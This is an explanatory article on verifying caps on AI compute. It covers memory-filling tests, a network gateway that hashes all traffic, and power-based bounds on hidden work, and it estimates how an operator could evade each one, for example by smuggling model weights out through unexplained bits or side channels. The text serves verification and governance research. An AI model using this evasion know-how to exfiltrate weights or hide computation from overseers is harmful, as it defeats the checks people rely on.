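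The memory test could exclude a large model altogether. The 30-billion-parameter model in the example takes up 60 gigabytes in 16-bit form, but the verifier's data leaves only 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100. In 4-bit form, though, it needs only about 15 gigabytes and would fit.

### Leaving no room in memory

The verifier could close that gap by filling the machine's memory completely. In Cankaya's version, the verifier loads random data into all of the memory, and the disks if necessary. It then asks for randomly chosen pieces and expects each one within a deadline. Random data can't be compressed, so an operator that wants space for a model has to overwrite some of it and fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes longer.

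If the operator overwrites 1% of the data and can't recover it in time, 300 requests have a 95% chance of exposing this. On an 80-gigabyte chip, 1% is 0.8 gigabytes, which is enough to hold a 400-million-parameter model at 16-bit precision but far too little for the model in the example.

The hard part is making sure the data isn't in a neighbouring machine, because servers in an AI data centre can read one another's memory very quickly over the network. Cankaya puts a local read at about 70 to 200 nanoseconds and a read from another server at 1,000 to 2,000, a difference that a probe attached directly to the server ought to detect. As far as he knows, nobody has yet demonstrated this. The verifier could also unplug the network cables during the test.

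Filling the memory of a pod of machines takes tens of minutes, or hours if the disks are filled too, and the machines can't do their normal work meanwhile. The method therefore can't monitor a chip while it runs the capped task, but it could show that other chips in the building were idle. It could also clear the machine before the task starts, so that the operator can't leave a second model or a worked-out answer in memory.

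This idea is at an early stage. Cankaya's paper is a working draft, which he published partly so that specialists could correct it. He cites early memory-wiping experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design, and treats the method as an optional addition to monitoring the network. His open questions include whether an operator could use spare flash storage that the verifier can't erase.

### Recording everything that crosses the network

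A verifier can try to stop anyone from getting the results of hidden work out of a data centre, instead of looking for the work inside the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world.

1. Guards and inspections ensure that the gateway is the only way in or out.
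2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a secret message, such as spare fields in its header. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one.
3. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents themselves.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-executes the declared work and checks that it gives the same output.

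The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The random values that the gateway writes into packets combine numbers from both sides, so neither side can choose them.

The check in step 4 is rarely perfect, so the important quantity is the amount of information in the output that the declared work can't explain. If re-execution gives a token probability p, the token carries −log₂(p) bits of unexplained information. A token with a probability of 99.9% carries 0.0014 bits, and one with a probability of 50% carries 1 bit. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system based on this quantity, in which the verifier would test randomly selected outputs. The paper includes a plan for a prototype but no results.

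Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would remain unexplained, because rounding makes honest replays differ slightly. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that adds up to 40 megabits per second. An operator that exploited all of it could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay could bring the figure close to zero. The operator could still leak information by faking hardware failures, but only about a thousand bits a day.

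Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

The gateway restricts the results that leave, not the computation inside. This matters a great deal for a cap on one task, because the operator may need to send out very little. For example, an operator could make ten attempts at a question and deliver only the best, so the other nine never cross the network. Choosing one answer out of ten adds at most log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, to what the output reveals. If the operator can choose the seed, even these bits disappear, because re-executing the chosen attempt reproduces the answer exactly.

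The gateway also does not limit hidden messages coming in, so an ordinary-looking prompt or web page could still contain a hint from work done elsewhere.

### Why a data centre is easier than a task

At their rated speed, 10,000 A100s running for 90 days could do about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the strictest power bound applied to all of them, an operator could hide at most 5.9% of that, or 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier could then rule out a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP, but the operator could still hide enough compute to run the 200,000-token task about 120 million times.

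Even this calculation assumes too much, because Kimpson and colleagues give no version of their bound for a whole facility. They leave that as an open question because the amount an operator could hide depends on how it chooses to divide the declared work among its chips.

The other methods also allow some leeway, so they work better against large violations than small ones. A data centre can leak information by radio, sound or its power lines as well as over the network, and Cankaya considers it far more practical to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, while a 5,000-token answer, at roughly four characters per token, would take under three minutes.

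Cankaya aims to make any evasion either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. A few undeclared tasks are probably too small to matter for an arms-control agreement about training, but a cap on a single task exists because somebody thinks that even a few do matter.

These sensors can only detect computation in the buildings where they are installed. To find data centres that the operator has kept secret, Baker and colleagues rely partly on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They note that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. It is therefore more likely to expose a secret data centre, which needs a large workforce to build and run, than an undeclared task that one engineer runs on a rented chip without telling anybody.

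Small discrepancies are also harder to act on. A failed check doesn't show what caused it, and Cankaya warns that a bit flipped by a cosmic ray can look the same as cheating. The operator would have to explain a shortfall of several months' work on a thousand chips, but a 38-second shortfall on one chip is hardly grounds for an accusation.

### A machine for one task

The prospects improve if the operator gives the capped task an isolated machine to itself, because no other customer's work can then provide cover.

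On one A100 over an hour, the task uses only about 1% of the chip's capacity, so the term in the power formula that depends on declared work almost vanishes. With the meter and a confirmed number format, the most the operator could hide falls from 4,180 peak-seconds to about 1,010. Under the strictest conditions it falls from 212 to about 143, which is still nearly four times the computation the task needs. Almost all of what remains comes from uncertainty about the overhead, which grows with every minute the machine is on.

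A shorter run therefore gives a tighter bound. If the task consists of parallel branches that the machine can finish in five minutes, the same formula gives a limit of about 13 hidden peak-seconds, or a third of the task. Kimpson and colleagues also calculate that measuring the overhead directly would reduce its uncertainty from 31.3 watts to 8.5. That would lower the five-minute bound to about 4 peak-seconds. This is precise enough to be useful for a cap, but it depends on every condition in the table, including a reliable clock reading, and on text generation behaving like the matrix multiplications in the study.

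Isolating the machine could also avoid the need to rely on the power meter. Both parties could wipe the machine by filling its memory, load software they had both inspected, and disconnect the network before the verifier hands over the prompt. The software would count the tokens and stop at 200,000. The verifier wouldn't have to infer what else was running, because it would have seen everything that went into the machine. Guards could make sure nobody changed the machine during the run.

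This limits all the computation behind the answer only if the prompt is new to the operator. A customer or a regulator can arrange that by writing the question and keeping it secret until the run begins. But when a laboratory writes its own research question, it may already have spent weeks of computing time on it, and the machine would show only what the final run used.

The network also has to stay disconnected, which rules out agents that search the web or call outside tools.
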